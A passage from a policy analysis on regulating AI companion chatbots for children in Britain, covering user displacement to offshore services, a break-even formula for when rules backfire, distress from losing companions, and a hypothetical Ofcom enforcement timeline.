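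Stored memory probably has a similar effect. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, 2026) analysed Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers, although they could not verify anyone's age. One user kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. Another thought a character recreated on a different service would not feel like the same companion. But some users copied their conversations into new accounts, and one built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool rather than wait for the original to come back.

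Users' attachment to a companion can also work against a regulator. Someone blocked from a pirate film site can watch the same film elsewhere, but a companion user may want one particular character and can use a VPN to return to it with its memories intact. A geo-block should therefore be less effective against established users than against newcomers. No study has tested this, but if it is right, a regulator should prefer a service that stays and complies to one that leaves.

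Subscriptions give regulators some leverage, but many children use free versions. The services' reliance on app stores could matter more. Parents can control installations on a child's phone. Most of the few young people in Thorn's survey who had made fake nudes had found the tool in an app store, and it is reasonable to expect that children find companion chatbots the same way. But this too is an inference, because nobody appears to have published the share of children who reach them through apps rather than browsers.

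### How much displacement a rule can bear

A rule backfires if the extra harm to children who move to worse services outweighs the benefit to those who stay. With *h*, *c* and *o* again standing for the harm before the rule, on a complying service and on an offshore one, the break-even share of children who move is

*m* = (*h* − *c*) / (*o* − *c*).

Suppose *h* is 1, *c* is 0.2 and *o* is 2, so that compliance removes four-fifths of the harm and the offshore service is twice as harmful as the old one. The break-even share is 0.8 / 1.8, or 44 per cent. Other values give very different answers:

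| Harm on a complying service | Offshore harm 1.2 | Offshore harm 2 | Offshore harm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 44% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 17% | 5% |

The simple formula leaves out children who give up companions and children who keep using the old version through a VPN. Let *q* be the share who give up, and assume that this brings their harm to zero. Let *v* be the share who keep the old version, with harm *h*. The break-even share becomes

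*m* = [(1 − *v*)(*h* − *c*) + *q* × *c*] / (*o* − *c*).

With the first set of values, if 30 per cent of children use a VPN and 10 per cent give up, the limit falls from 44 to 32 per cent. VPN users are no worse off than before, but they get none of the benefit that would offset harm to the children who move.

Browsing records of American adults show that, of the time they had spent on pornography sites that later restricted access under state laws, about 60 per cent stayed on those sites, 20 per cent moved to sites that ignored the law and 20 per cent stopped. If children's use of companion services divided in the same way and the offshore service was twice as harmful, the rule would leave total harm unchanged. But these figures cover only adults' use of pornography sites, and most of the restricted sites had closed to the public in those states instead of offering a safer version.

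Losing a companion may itself do harm. Do and colleagues studied about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of their 30 cases, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used discussions of films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant as comparisons to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes, and grief-related language became more emotionally intense. Several of these effects were larger when the change removed something that had sustained the relationship.

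This is evidence of distress in online communities, but it doesn't show that more people harmed themselves. A shutdown may also bring upset users to a forum they seldom visit, which would raise the average even if nobody else's mood had changed. Still, the calculation should include this distress. If the transition adds an average harm of *d* per child, the limit in the simple formula becomes (*h* − *c* − *d*) / (*o* − *c*). With the first set of values and *d* at 0.1, the limit falls from 44 to 39 per cent.

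Researchers could estimate most of these quantities:

- For *h* and *c*, they could run the same test conversations on a service before and after it complies, and ask children how many hours they use it.
- For *o*, they would need to test the services that children actually move to. Testing the worst chatbot on the internet would exaggerate the danger.
- For *m*, *q* and *v*, they could follow the same children for a year and record which services they use and how they reach them.
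- For *d*, they could measure the children's wellbeing before and after a planned change, and compare them with users of services that had not changed.

In eSafety's Australian survey, 4 per cent of children who had used an AI assistant or companion said one had shared a nude picture or video with them, and 3 per cent said one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them. But just over a tenth of these children had used a companion, so the figures mostly describe assistants such as ChatGPT. Separate results for each service would be much more useful.

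Companies' complaint totals can't supply the missing information. Over three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide and Nomi confirmed two, but Character.AI has far more users. Chub AI's terms did not mention self-harm, so its users could not report it as a breach.

### One service, from notice to blocking

A hypothetical ten-person company in Hong Kong runs a companion website and phone app with 150,000 British users. Chat is free, a subscription adds explicit pictures, and users can publish characters for other people. The company does not check users' ages. The Online Safety Act already covers this service because of the published characters and the explicit pictures.

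The timings below come from Ofcom's earlier cases, except for the court stage, which is a guess.

1. In the first month, Ofcom tests the service. An investigator opens an account, records what a child could reach and buys a month's subscription to identify the company's bank. This needs no special power. Ofcom can also tell Apple and Google if the app's age rating looks wrong, and they can correct it or remove the app under their own rules.
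2. In the second month, Ofcom sends an information notice asking for the company's risk assessment, its British user numbers and the names of its suppliers. Ignoring the notice is an offence. Meta, X and TikTok failed to persuade a court that Ofcom's demands for data were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. That ruling strengthens the power on paper, but the Hong Kong company has much less to fear from a British court than Meta does.
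3. Ofcom investigates, issues a provisional decision and considers the company's response. Its past cases took from about four months to 13 months to reach a fine, so the final decision would arrive between the sixth month and the fifteenth. Proving what a chatbot does may take longer than proving that a pornography site has no age check.
4. The final decision orders changes and imposes a fine, which the company has at least 28 days to pay. Ofcom can send the decision to the company's card network and to search engines. They may act voluntarily, and doing so could hurt the company more than the fine.
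5. If the breach continues, Ofcom asks a court for business disruption measures. It could seek site blocking and app store removal from the start, arguing that cutting off payments won't protect children who chat for free. Three to six months is a plausible allowance for the court, but Ofcom has no completed case to go by.
6. Once a block is in place, someone has to watch for mirror sites. Unless the court has made an order that Ofcom can extend, each new address could mean another application.

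On these assumptions, blocking would begin between ten months and almost two years after the first test. The company would probably comply or leave Britain sooner, since several pornography providers added checks or left before Ofcom went to court. Even if enforcement eventually works, children could use the unsafe version in the meantime.

Much of the delay comes from procedures that protect the company. Ofcom said in evidence quoted in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) that it must base decisions on robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let firms respond. Smith, a lawyer who writes about internet regulation, considers such burdens normal when Parliament gives a regulator wide powers. In an urgent case, the easier interim orders that Griffiths suggested could bring the court stage forward by months.

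Britain's Information Commissioner could demand urgent compliance with data protection law while Ofcom prepares for court, much as Italy's regulator did with Replika.

The British piracy blocks suggest that Ofcom should also pursue several services at once. If it pursued only one, that company's users could move to a rival before Ofcom had finished the case. Ten simultaneous test purchases would cost very little, though ten investigations would need more staff.

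### What enforcement would cost other people

Age checks put adults' privacy at greater risk on a companion service than on a casino site. A user may have told the companion about an affair, an illness or thoughts of suicide, and a badly designed check would link those conversations to a passport or a face. Character.AI's bankruptcy has already raised the question of what happens to millions of users' private conversations, as KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* noted. France's "double anonymity" standard would reduce the risk by keeping users' identities from the service. A regulator has good reason to require something similar before asking a small foreign company to collect documents from adults.

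Governments may also be tempted to block the remaining ways around age checks. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns of pressure to ban VPNs or Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, and to restrict which operating systems people can install. But employers use VPNs to protect their staff's connections, and anyone may want to browse privately. Such a ban would be hard to justify just to protect a few thousand teenagers from unsafe companion chatbots, since a rule can do considerable good without protecting every teenager.

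Some lawful services would disappear too. ITIF counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states by August 2026 and feared that differing rules would complicate compliance. A large company can hire lawyers for that, but a small one may block the whole United States, even if its chatbot is harmless. Smith reports a similar complaint in Britain, that the Act discourages small, low-risk forums.

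Regulators can make losing a companion service less distressing without abandoning the rule. Do and colleagues found that 22 of the 30 changes they studied came with no practical help for users, such as a way to export conversations, and the lack of help was linked to worse immediate reactions on several measures. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) adds that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to undo it, while those who ended the relationship themselves had more closure. A geo-block may look reversible to users who know about VPNs. If there is no immediate danger, a regulator could ask a departing service to give users a few weeks' notice, a copy of their chat history and a clear statement that the service is closing. The regulator would have reason to skip the notice period if a suicidal child were talking to a dangerous chatbot, provided someone offered the child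 other help.

The levers that work best also give private companies the most power. Visa, Apple and Google can each cut off a companion service faster than a court can, and none of them has to hear from the service's users first. Romantic companions could easily be treated the way sexual games were, because they are embarrassing to defend and bring a card network little revenue.

A regulator can limit this by asking for the narrowest measure that would protect children. An app store could raise an app's age rating and enforce it before resorting to removal. A card network could give the provider a deadline to add age checks before its bank closed the account. If the app store or card network still cut off a lawful adult service, the regulator could at least say publicly that it had not asked for that.
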